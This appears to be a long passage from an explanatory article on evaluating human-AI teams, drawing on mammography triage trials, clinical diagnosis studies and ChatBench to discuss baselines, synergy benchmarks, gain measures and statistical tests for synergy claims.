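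The trial's registry entry, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, set out the hypothesis that AI could cut the workload by more than half without worse detection or recall rates. The first two parts held up. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in detection ran from 6.6% to 24.4%, according to the abstract in Cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). But the interval for the increase in recalls ran from 9.0% to 20.6%, and the researchers had set a margin of 5%. The AI strategy therefore failed the non-inferiority test for recalls by a wide margin. (A news report by Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly says that it passed.)

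The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of these, standard reading alone found 24, and the AI strategy alone found 54. The software had cleared 11 of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, and the radiologists using AI had seen the other 13 without recalling the women.

We can split the gain here as we did in the running example. On the 19,917 cleared examinations, standard reading found 11 cancers and the AI strategy found none. On the 11,384 referred examinations, standard reading found 187 and the AI strategy found 228. The net gain of 30 cancers combines a loss of 11 on the cleared examinations with a gain of 41 on the referred ones. The AI strategy saved work by leaving the cleared examinations unread, but it found the extra cancers in the referred examinations, which radiologists still read.

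The extra recalls came from the referred examinations too, since the AI strategy allowed no recalls from examinations the software had cleared. Radiologists using AI recalled about 15% of the women whose examinations they read, compared with at most 13% of the same women under standard reading. The AI's marks may have made the radiologists more likely to recall women. The mix of cases may have had the same effect, because known cancers made up 2.1% of the referred examinations compared with 0.8% of all examinations. The trial can't separate these effects, but a third arm in which radiologists read only the referred examinations, without AI support, would have helped.

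The changes in detection and recall depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 women and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, both stayed about the same, and the number of readings still fell by 65.5%. Nine of the 11 cancers that the software cleared were in tomosynthesis examinations. A clinic that uses only tomosynthesis should therefore expect to save work but not to find more cancers.

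### Cancers that both strategies missed

The trial provides no count of the cancers that both strategies missed. These would normally come to light as interval cancers, but OncoDaily reports that interval cancers could not be assessed in this paired design. One difficulty is that if either strategy found a woman's cancer, she would go on to treatment, so the cancer could never appear later as a failure of the strategy that missed it. The Swedish MASAI trial could compare interval cancers because each woman went through only one process.

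Counting the missing cancers would lower both sensitivity estimates, but it wouldn't change the comparison of detection rates, since it would add nothing to either the 198 or the 228. Against the 252 known cancers, standard reading has a sensitivity of 79% and the AI strategy 90%. If both had missed another 60, the figures would be 63% and 73%. Similarly, 11 is the minimum number of cancers among the cleared examinations, because it includes only those the standard readers noticed.

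It is also unclear how much the extra detections benefited the women. The AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, but only 10% more invasive cancers.

### Accuracy, recalls and workload together

The AI strategy in AITIC looks slightly worse than double reading on overall accuracy. With the 252 known cancers as the reference standard, double reading made 1,303 false alarms and missed 54 cancers, for an accuracy of 95.7%. The AI strategy made 1,495 false alarms and missed 24 cancers, for an accuracy of 95.1%. It needed far fewer readings and found 30 more cancers, but its accuracy was lower because it also made 192 more false alarms.

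Reporting only cancers and workload would be misleading too, because that leaves out the recalls. Per 1,000 women, the AI strategy found about one more cancer, caused about six more false alarms and saved nearly 1,300 readings. A programme with too few radiologists might gladly accept that trade-off, while one with long waits for follow-up tests might not.

The trade-off between recalls and detection can be quite different in other studies. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled earlier studies and found that triage cut recalls by 11% with no clear change in detection. Most of these studies were simulations that reused radiologists' old decisions. If software only clears examinations and the old decisions stand for the rest, neither recalls nor detected cancers can rise. In one Swedish simulation in the review, clearing about half the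 examinations lowered the recall rate from 3.6% to 2.8% and detection from 8.6 to 8.2 per 1,000. Both could rise in AITIC because its radiologists made new decisions with AI support.

The German study by Eisemann and colleagues shows how many cancers automatic clearing might miss. Radiologists in its AI group still read the examinations that the software had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 women from these examinations, and 20 had cancer. If the software had cleared the tagged examinations automatically, it would have spared 1,885 healthy women a recall but missed those 20 cancers at screening. When the researchers simulated this, the recall rate was 15% lower than in the control group, and the detection rate was still 16.7% higher.

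The count of readings also overstates the time saved, because the examinations that software clears tend to be quick to read. In the same study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. At those speeds, AITIC's 63.6% cut in readings would save only about half of the reading time. The 222 additional recalls would take up some of the time saved, since each recalled woman needs further imaging and sometimes a biopsy.

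## What should a mixed pipeline be measured against?

A mixed pipeline can beat people alone and still make poor use of the two sources it combines. In the running example, people get 80% of 1,000 cases right, the AI gets 88% and the mixture gets 85%. Suppose people score 90% and the AI 86% on 500 routine cases, while people score 70% and the AI 90% on the other 500.

### Four benchmarks

The easiest benchmark to beat is people alone, who are right in 80% of cases. The next is the better single source, the AI, at 88%. A third is the better source for each case. If people decided the routine cases and the AI decided the rest, each would get 450 right, for a total of 90%.

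The most demanding benchmark is an ideal selector, which is right whenever either source is right. If errors are independent within each half, both sources are wrong on 0.10 × 0.14 = 1.4% of the routine cases and 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the others. That makes 22 cases in all, so the ideal selector scores 97.8%.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Mixture (85%) minus benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80% | +5 points |
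| Better single source | 88% | −3 points |
| Better source for each case | 90% | −5 points |
| Ideal selector, independent errors | 97.8% | −12.8 points |

Riedl and Weidmann give formulas for the last three. Let p be the probability that people get a particular case right and q the probability that the AI does. Averaging over all cases:

B₀ (better single source) = the larger of mean(p) and mean(q)

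B₁ (better source for each case) = mean of max(p, q)

B₂ (ideal selector) = mean of 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

They also define a synergy index, (mixture − B₀) / (B₂ − B₀), which is 0 when the mixture matches the better single source and 1 when it matches the ideal selector. The mixture in the example scores −3 / 9.8, or about −0.3.

An organisation choosing between pipelines needs to compare a mixed pipeline with B₀, because it could use the better source alone. It could reach B₁ only if someone could identify each case's type in advance. B₂ assumes an ideal selector, which nobody can run because it would have to know the right answer, so falling short of B₂ is no reason to reject a pipeline. B₂ is useful mainly for estimating how much an organisation could gain by combining the two sources better.

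Settling disagreements at random is a useful lower benchmark for a mixed pipeline. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) show in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that this rule, which ignores confidence, scores the average of its two members. In the running example, that average is 84%, and the mixture scores only one point higher.

### How shared errors lower the ceiling

The 97.8% assumes independent errors, but in practice people and the AI tend to fail on the same cases. Guo and colleagues give the probability that both are wrong as

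e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Applied to each half of the running example, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the ideal selector's score to 96.6%, a correlation of 0.3 lowers it to 94.2%, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 91.8%. The lowest possible figure is 90%. At that point, the better source in each half makes no errors that the other source avoids, so an ideal selector can do no better than B₁.

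An evaluator who has both sources' answers to the same cases can count how often both are wrong instead of assuming that their errors are independent. Campagner and colleagues publish such counts for seven clinical studies. In one, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of colorectal lesions, first alone and then with a real AI tool. The endoscopists were right 76.9% of the time alone and 80.2% with the AI, which was right 72.9% of the time by itself. If errors had been independent, the endoscopist and the AI would both have been wrong in 6.3% of readings, but both were wrong in 13.0%. The ideal selector's score was therefore 87.0%, not 93.7%. The endoscopists with AI achieved a third of the possible gain over the better source, which would seem to be only a fifth if the ceiling were calculated by assuming independence.

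The endoscopists also corrected 245 readings that both they and the AI had first got wrong, which no selector could do. Some of these corrections may have come from looking at the clip a second time.

### Conversations with two models

Riedl and Weidmann's main data come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which reports an experiment built from 396 multiple-choice questions. In the part Riedl and Weidmann analysed, 667 people each answered three questions alone and then nine others with a chatbot. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

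Working alone, Llama was right 39% of the time, people 55.5% and GPT-4o 71%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16. They report that people working with either model were more accurate than both people alone and that model alone.

But the result for GPT-4o depends on how the model took the test alone. Chang and colleagues tested the models in several ways. In one, the model saw five solved examples and then had to reply with a single letter, without any working. In another, it could answer in its own words, and GPT-4o then picked out the letter it had chosen. Averaged over the 396 questions, the letter-only scores match the 71% and 39% that Riedl and Weidmann use. The free-text scores are far higher:

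| Model | People alone | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free text | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 39% | 64% | 69% or 73% |

(The two figures for people with Llama are for those who went straight to the chatbot and those who first answered alone. With GPT-4o, both groups scored 78%.)

People with GPT-4o scored seven points higher than the AI alone when it answered with only a letter, but nine points lower than the AI alone when it answered in free text. The free-text baseline is fairer because the chatbot in the experiment could also write out its reasoning. People with Llama outscored both people alone and the AI alone on either baseline, so the evidence for synergy is much stronger for Llama, the weaker model.

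The same problem affects the finding that people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann used the letter-only test to identify those questions. GPT-4o scored 49% on high-school maths in that test and 85% in free text, so it could probably solve many of the "unsolvable" questions when allowed to show its working.

Part of GPT-4o's shortfall comes from what people typed. Participants couldn't copy and paste the question, and many left something out or asked a different question. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a person gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations.

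Riedl and Weidmann switch to the free-text scores for the benchmarks B₀, B₁ and B₂. They report how the mixture compares with B₁ and B₂ on questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong. On these questions, people with AI beat the better source for each case by 4.6 points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). People whose skill at working with AI was one standard deviation above average beat the ideal selector by 7.0 points (0.2 to 13.5). These estimates come from a statistical model and cover only the questions where choosing between two answers helps least, so they don't show how the mixture compares on all 396 questions.

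A pair can beat the ideal selector because a conversation can produce an answer that neither would have given alone. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that the model nearly always got wrong alone but a person using the model got right. The model had supplied the right answer in nearly half of those conversations. The person's wording may have helped, but a conversation also gives the model several attempts, whereas B₂ allows it only one. A fairer ceiling would give the model alone the same number of attempts.

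Every participant worked alone before working with AI, so practice or tiredness could have affected the gain. To check, Riedl and Weidmann had another group answer two sets of questions alone before getting the chatbot. This group did slightly worse on the second set, which suggests that the fixed order made the gain look a little too small. The choice of task is a more serious limit, because multiple-choice questions have a maximum score, and a newer model that answered nearly all of them correctly would leave people almost nothing to add.

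### One-way advice

Riedl and Weidmann's second dataset covers advice without conversation and comes from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive and answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Those given advice saw the AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with advice | Ideal selector |
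|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| Logic questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85.5% |

People with advice beat both sources on all three tasks, but achieved only 38%, 36% and 21% of the possible gain over the better source. Riedl and Weidmann still contrast this with conversation, because the gains came only from questions the AI got right. On book reviews, advice raised accuracy by 6.3 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 10.9 points where the AI was wrong. If people kept using the advice the same way, the gain from advice would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell from 84% to about 63%.

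That is a good reason not to assume the result would hold with a worse AI. The contrast with conversation is less certain, because the evidence that people in conversation gained where the AI failed comes partly from the letter-only test.

The result for the logic questions may not hold for other questions either. The test had only 20 questions, and the AI got seven wrong. When Riedl and Weidmann treated these as a sample of the questions the researchers might have used, the 95% interval for the advantage over the better source ran from −2.1 to 9.9 points. The advantage on both kinds of review remained above zero.

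### Choosing the better source after seeing the results

Using the same results to choose the better source and to set the benchmark tends to inflate that source's score, just as choosing the best of several thresholds does.

Suppose people and the AI both have a true accuracy of 80%, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 3 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the higher of the two estimates averages

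80 + 3/√π = 81.7%

A mixture with a true accuracy of 81% would be one point better than both sources, but on average it would seem 0.7 points worse than whichever source scored higher. The bias therefore makes synergy harder to detect.

The higher of the two estimates overstates the better source's accuracy most when the sources are close. With true accuracies of 80% and 83%, the bias is about 0.6 points, and with 80% and 88% it is less than 0.1. Testing both sources on the same cases usually reduces the bias, because an easy set of cases raises both scores together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates, the bias for equal sources falls from 1.7 points to 1.2.

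The bias can be much larger for B₁, which requires a choice for every case. If two sources each have an 80% chance of being right on every case, B₁ is also 80%. But an evaluator who has five answers per case from each source, and counts the score of whichever source did better on that case, will estimate B₁ at 89.5% on average. With only one answer from each, the average estimate is 96%, which is the ideal selector's score. Riedl and Weidmann reduce this problem with a statistical model that pulls noisy estimates towards the average.

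The simplest remedy is to use earlier data to choose the better source in advance. Without such data, an evaluator can choose the source using some of the cases and score on the rest. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used a repeated form of this method, called cross-validation, to decide how much weight to give physicians and models. They set the weights on a fifth of the cases, tested them on the other four fifths, and repeated this with different divisions. Splitting leaves fewer cases for choosing the source, so the evaluator will sometimes pick the worse one and make the benchmark slightly too easy.

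An evaluator can also avoid choosing between the baselines by comparing the mixture with each source separately and claiming synergy only if the confidence intervals for both differences lie above zero. A small study will often fail this test even when the synergy is real, but the test prevents a lucky score from determining which comparison counts.

### Would a second person do as well?

A mixed pipeline might beat one person working alone because any second opinion helps. To find out whether the AI matters, a study needs a control group in which a second person takes the AI's place.

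In the running example, three people could vote on every case without AI. If their errors were independent within each half, the majority would be right on 97.2% of the routine cases and 78.4% of the others, or 87.8% overall. That is nearly three points better than the mixture of people and AI. Real colleagues would gain less because they share training and habits. Still, the calculation shows why a gain over one person isn't enough to credit the AI.

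Evidence from medicine supports this. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, combined independent diagnoses from ten people for each of 1,333 cases. This raised accuracy substantially without any diagnoses from an AI model.

Zöller and colleagues directly compared a second person with an AI. They used 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made of 2,133 written cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. Physicians could give a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and each model listed five. Software matched different names for the same disease, then gave one point to each first choice, half a point to each second choice and a third of a point to each third choice. It multiplied the points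 by the weight of the physician or model and ranked the diagnoses by their totals. If a physician listed pneumonia and then heart failure, while a model with equal weight listed only heart failure, heart failure would win by 1.5 points to 1.

Grouping physicians greatly reduced missed diagnoses, even without AI. Individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their list in 49% of cases, but groups of five missed it in only 22%. Individual models missed it in 34% to 54%. Adding even the weakest model, which was worse than the average physician, usually helped a group of physicians slightly.

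The crucial comparison kept the number of opinions the same. Zöller and colleagues compared groups of physicians with groups in which a model replaced one of them. Replacing a physician with either of the two best models gave more accurate results. The third- and fourth-best models had this advantage only on some measures and for some group sizes. So the better models contributed something that another physician did not. (A combination of all five models also beat an extra physician, but that comparison counts five opinions as one.)

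Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different errors. When two models were both wrong, they named the same wrong disease more often than a physician and a model did when both were wrong. Physician and model errors were still correlated, however. The published percentages imply that an individual physician and the best-performing model both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent. That is a correlation of about 0.3, and it lowers the ideal selector's score for the pair from 83% to 76%.

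The physicians and models never saw each other's answers, so the study doesn't show what happens when a doctor reads a model's suggestion. The cases were written summaries that editors had selected partly for their educational value, and the researchers think the gains in a clinic would be smaller. The models are also old. Adding physicians helped the best model least, so a stronger model would probably gain less from physicians.

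A clinic that could never afford a second doctor should compare a doctor using the AI with a doctor working alone. A hospital that could pay for either the AI or a second doctor should test both options. A developer who claims that the AI provides information a colleague wouldn't should also test both.

### When can a team beat both its members?

Three theoretical papers from 2026 try to explain why some teams achieve synergy and others don't. Guo and colleagues study rules that combine two team members' answers using each member's confidence. In their model, no such rule can beat the better member once the correlation between the two members' errors reaches a certain threshold. Above it, both members are unsure in most of their disagreements, so confidence is a poor guide to who is right.

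The threshold is hard to use. For two equally accurate sources that are right about half the time, it is about 0.5. Guo and colleagues note that the formula is exact only close to chance, yet they also apply it to sources with 75% or 80% accuracy. For the running example it gives a threshold of about 3.1, which is meaningless because a correlation can't exceed 1. Their general point is more useful, that disagreement helps only if someone can tell which side to believe. The result also doesn't cover conversations that produce new answers.

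Campagner and colleagues derive two conditions that an evaluator can check directly. Suppose the team always keeps an answer that the people and the AI agree on. It then beats the AI alone only if people are right more often than wrong when they overrule the AI, and it beats people alone only if they are right more often than wrong when they switch to the AI's answer.

A study of knee scans shows how a team can meet one condition and fail the other. When radiologists switched to the AI's answer, they were right 46 times and wrong 21. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238. They scored 76.3% alone and 77.3% with AI, while the AI alone scored 80.2%. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would have given 78.3%.

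In all four clinical studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the people. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors. Arithmetic alone may explain much of the lack of synergy. In the knee study, the AI was right in 56% of the disagreements, so radiologists who overruled it at random would have been wrong more often than right. All four studies also used a simulated AI, so they are weak evidence about how people respond to a real one.

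Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express a mixed pipeline's gain over people deciding alone as the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly. Their main example of bad use is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a physician puts the chance of a disease at 20%, and a blood test multiplies the odds by four, raising the chance to 50%. If the AI's recommendation rests on the same test and the physician treats it as separate evidence, the estimate rises to 80%.

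In this model, the best pipeline depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, people using the AI do best until it becomes so good that it should decide alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, a better one improves them, and an even better one should decide alone. With high overlap, the best pipeline switches directly from people alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues conclude that if people don't get better at using a steadily improving AI, it will eventually do better without them.

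Amin and colleagues also describe cases in which a mixed pipeline can do better than even the ideal selector. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients and a doctor should treat it only if its probability exceeds 50%. A physician has evidence that multiplies the odds of disease by 20, and the AI has different, independent evidence that does the same. Each alone puts the probability at about 17% and decides against treatment. If the patient has the disease, both are wrong, and a selector has no right answer to choose. But a physician who combined both pieces of evidence would put the probability at 80% and treat the patient.

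## How does the choice of baseline change the reported gain?

In the running example, the mixture gets 850 of 1,000 cases right, people alone get 800, and the AI alone gets 880. A vendor who uses people alone as the baseline can truthfully say that AI cuts errors by 25%, and a critic who uses the AI alone can truthfully reply that keeping people in the process raises errors by 25%. Both report a relative change in errors, which makes the effect sound large.

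### Five ways to state a gain

The simplest measure of gain is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points. The relative change in accuracy is that difference divided by the baseline's accuracy, and the relative change in errors is the same difference divided by the baseline's error rate. The share of the gap closed is the mixed pipeline's gain over people divided by the AI's lead over people, so it uses both baselines.

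| Measure | Against people alone | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +5 | −3 |
| Relative change in accuracy | +6.25% | −3.4% |
| Relative change in errors | −25% | +25% |
| Share of the gap closed | 62.5% (uses both baselines) | |

A headline could truthfully use any of these figures. In the first column, the same 50 decisions can be reported as 5 points when divided by all 1,000 cases, 6.25% when divided by the 800 right answers, or 25% when divided by the 200 wrong ones.

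Each figure leaves something out. A five-point gain could start from 50% or from 90%. Readers can easily mistake a 6.25% rise in accuracy for 6.25 points. A 25% cut in errors could mean 50 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, or just one fewer if people made only four to begin with. The mixture is still worse than the AI alone, even though 62.5% sounds like a success.

Like accuracy, all four measures give a missed disease and a false alarm equal weight. The 25% rise in errors relative to the AI, for example, combines 25% fewer missed diseases with 50% more false alarms.

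The fifth measure, a standardised effect size, divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation, often that of the participants' scores. Researchers use it to pool results from studies that use different scales. The three totals aren't enough to calculate it, because they don't show how much scores varied between participants.

When a gain is measured in standard deviations, its size can depend heavily on how many cases each person judges. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% unaided to 72.3% with AI. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 12 points between clinicians, so the gain of 6.1 points is about half a standard deviation. But each clinician judged only about 15 images with AI, and on a test that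 short, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points. With 150 images each, scores would have varied less, and the same gain could have been more than one standard deviation.

### Relative and absolute reductions

OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported that an AI tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated a sample of the visits.

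The paper also reports that the tool averted one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits and one treatment error per 13.9 visits, which are reductions of 5.5 and 7.2 percentage points. The tool therefore prevented more treatment errors than diagnostic errors, although the relative reduction was larger for diagnostic errors. This is because treatment errors were more common. The figures imply that clinicians without the tool made treatment errors in about 57% of visits and diagnostic errors in about 35%.

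The choice of measure can affect decisions. According to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, clinicians are more willing to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as lowering it from 2% to 1%, though both descriptions can fit the same drug. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a reporting guideline, therefore recommends giving both absolute and relative effects. But reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trials gave both.

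One advantage of relative effects is that they tend to vary less between populations with different levels of risk. *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, an article about heart and kidney trials, recommends estimating a patient's absolute benefit by applying the relative effect to that patient's own risk. The same method is riskier with AI tools, which may mostly catch mistakes that experts don't make. In McCabe's mammography study, for example, detection rose among general radiologists but did not change significantly among specialists.

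The study by Korom and colleagues had no AI-only arm, so its results show a gain over people but not a gain over the AI or the share of the gap closed. An AI-only arm would have required a different system, since this one works by checking a clinician's notes.

### When the share of the gap misleads

The share of the gap closed is a common measure in research on training AI models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and called this measure "performance gap recovered". A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2.

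The upper end of that scale was meant as a ceiling, but a mixed pipeline can beat the AI's score and so close more than 100% of the gap. The measure also becomes unstable when the two ends are close, a problem that *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) notes for a similar formula. If the AI in the running example scored 80.1% instead of 88%, the mixture would close 5,000% of the gap. If it scored 79.9%, the figure would be −5,000%, although the mixture would still be about five points better than either the human or the AI alone.

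The sign flips because the AI is now worse than people. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid when the supposedly weaker baseline scores higher. This happened in *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 experienced programmers and five language models on coding tasks. The AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89% and the two together 31.11%. The formula gives −67%, even though the two together did much better than either alone.

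The same result looks very different depending on the baseline and the measure:

| Measure | Against people alone | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +12.2 | +30.4 |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.6 | 46 |
| Relative change in failures | −15% | −31% |

The ratio of 46 is fragile because the AI's score is close to zero. A rate of 0.67% is equivalent to three successes in 450 attempts, and one more success would cut the ratio to 35.

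The AI-only score was low by design, because Luo and colleagues accepted a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of the examples and every other model they tried solved at most 10%. They also added repetitive work and unfamiliar programming tools to make the tasks slow for people without AI. The benchmark shows that people and AI can achieve synergy on tasks chosen to require both. A software company's ordinary work would include many tasks that the AI could do alone, so the gain from people and AI working together, compared with AI alone, would probably be much smaller.

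### Ceiling effects

A pipeline that is already 98% accurate can improve by at most two points. Gaining one point halves its errors, from 20 per 1,000 cases to 10. At 60% accuracy, one point removes only 2.5% of the errors, 10 out of 400. In general:

relative reduction in errors = gain in points / (100 − baseline accuracy in %)

A gain in points looks smaller against a stronger baseline, which leaves less room for improvement. The choice of baseline therefore matters when the human and AI scores are far apart. If people score 60% and the AI scores 98%, a mixture that scores 99% gains 39 points over people and one point over the AI. It also makes half as many errors as the AI, which may justify using the mixture if each error is serious.

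When baseline accuracy is already close to 100%, a few cases can produce a large relative gain. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, senior clinicians diagnosed a brain abnormality with 96.8% accuracy. A formula that gave equal weight to the clinician's confidence and the AI's estimate reached 98.1%, which removed about 40% of the errors. But the comparison used only 100 selected cases, so the 1.3-point gain is little more than one case per clinician.

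Flaws in a dataset can also make a perfect score unattainable, as *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) points out. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a pipeline that gets every case right will score 99%. A rise from 98% to 99%, which appears to halve the pipeline's errors, might then remove all of its real ones.

### Six clinical settings

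The six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed come from two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. One is the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues. The other is a chest X-ray experiment, which Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*.

Clinicians and models gave probabilities, which Khosravi and Huo scored with the Brier reward:

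reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability of disease, and y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. A clinician who says 70% gets a reward of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the patient has the disease and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if not. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.75 every time. The reward therefore depends on whether clinicians are confident in the right cases, which accuracy doesn't measure.

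The table gives the gains with their standard errors in brackets. The last column follows from the two gains.

| Setting | Readings | Gain over clinicians | Gain over the model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, random order, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, random order, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) | 14% |
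| Chest X-ray, AI always second, no history | 875 | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, AI always second, with history | 875 | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) | 40% |
| Melanoma, AI | 1,508 | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) | 69% |

The estimates agree in direction across all settings, but not all are statistically clear. Khosravi and Huo count a gain as established if its one-sided 95% lower bound, the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors, is above zero. Four of the six gains over clinicians pass this test. The two that fail come from the chest X-ray settings in which radiologists had the patient's history.

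The six shortfalls against the model are 1.9 to 3.2 times their standard errors. Five are statistically significant on the usual two-sided test, and the sixth (melanoma with AI but no explanations) falls just short of significance. All six are significant on a one-sided test. The six results aren't independent, though, because they come from two studies and both melanoma settings share the same baselines.

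The chest X-ray gains are tiny. For a patient who has the disease, predicting 71% instead of 70% adds about 0.006 to the reward, roughly the gain in the first row. The melanoma gain of 0.0836 equals the gain from predicting 92% instead of 70%. In the original analysis of the X-ray experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. They found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own information.

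The order of the readings may explain some of the differences between settings. In the first two rows, radiologists read each case in four sessions at least two weeks apart, with and without AI in random order. In the next two rows, the radiologists always read without AI first, so the gain includes any benefit from a second look. The gains are larger in those rows, but the radiologists also came from different organisations.

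The reference standard for the X-rays was the opinion of five specialists, since most chest conditions have no definitive test. CheXpert, an older model that used only the image, still scored higher than radiologists who had the image, the patient's history and the model's prediction.

The scoring rule can change which tool looks better. Clinicians had a slightly lower Brier reward when the AI explained its answers, but Chanda and colleagues found that their balanced accuracy was slightly higher with explanations (73.2%) than without (72.3%). The explanations also raised clinicians' confidence by about 12%. This may account for the reversal, because the Brier reward penalises confident mistakes heavily and can fall when confidence rises but accuracy barely changes.

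### Why a claim to beat both needs two passed tests

A claim of synergy requires the mixture to pass the tests against both baselines. It does not do so in any of the six settings, even where its gain over clinicians is clear.

Running several tests usually increases the risk of a false positive. If there is no real effect and a researcher runs two independent tests at the 5% level, announcing a discovery when either is significant, the risk is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Researchers correct for this by making each test stricter.

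No correction for multiple testing is necessary when both tests have to pass. Suppose the mixture is better than people but no better than the AI. A false claim of synergy would require it to pass the test against the AI, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other test too cannot raise that risk. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that the researcher has only one opportunity to make the false claim. Khosravi and Huo checked the rule in 20,000 simulated evaluations of a mixture that was better than the AI but only equal to people. The rule wrongly classified the mixture as better than both less than 5% of the time.

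The exemption covers one claim about one pipeline. A researcher who tested six settings and claimed synergy if any of them passed both tests would need a correction, because the risk of a false claim could reach 26% if the settings were independent.

Requiring a result to pass two tests makes real synergy harder to establish. If two independent tests each have 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real gain), both will pass only 64% of the time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) therefore recommends adjusting the power of the tests instead of the significance level. With 90% power for each test, both will pass at least 80% of the time.

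The smaller gain usually determines how large the study must be. Suppose a mixture is truly three percentage points more accurate than people and one point more accurate than the AI, and that in each comparison exactly one of the two is right on 16% of cases. With 90% power per test, Khosravi and Huo's formula gives about 1,500 cases for the comparison with people and 13,700 for the comparison with the AI. A study of 2,000 cases would probably confirm the gain over people but not the gain over the AI, leaving the claim of synergy unresolved.

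### A non-significant difference doesn't show equality

A small study can miss a real difference between a mixed pipeline and the AI alone, yet researchers sometimes call the two equal because a test found no significant difference. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* notes that reducing the number of participants makes a non-significant result more likely without making the groups any more alike.

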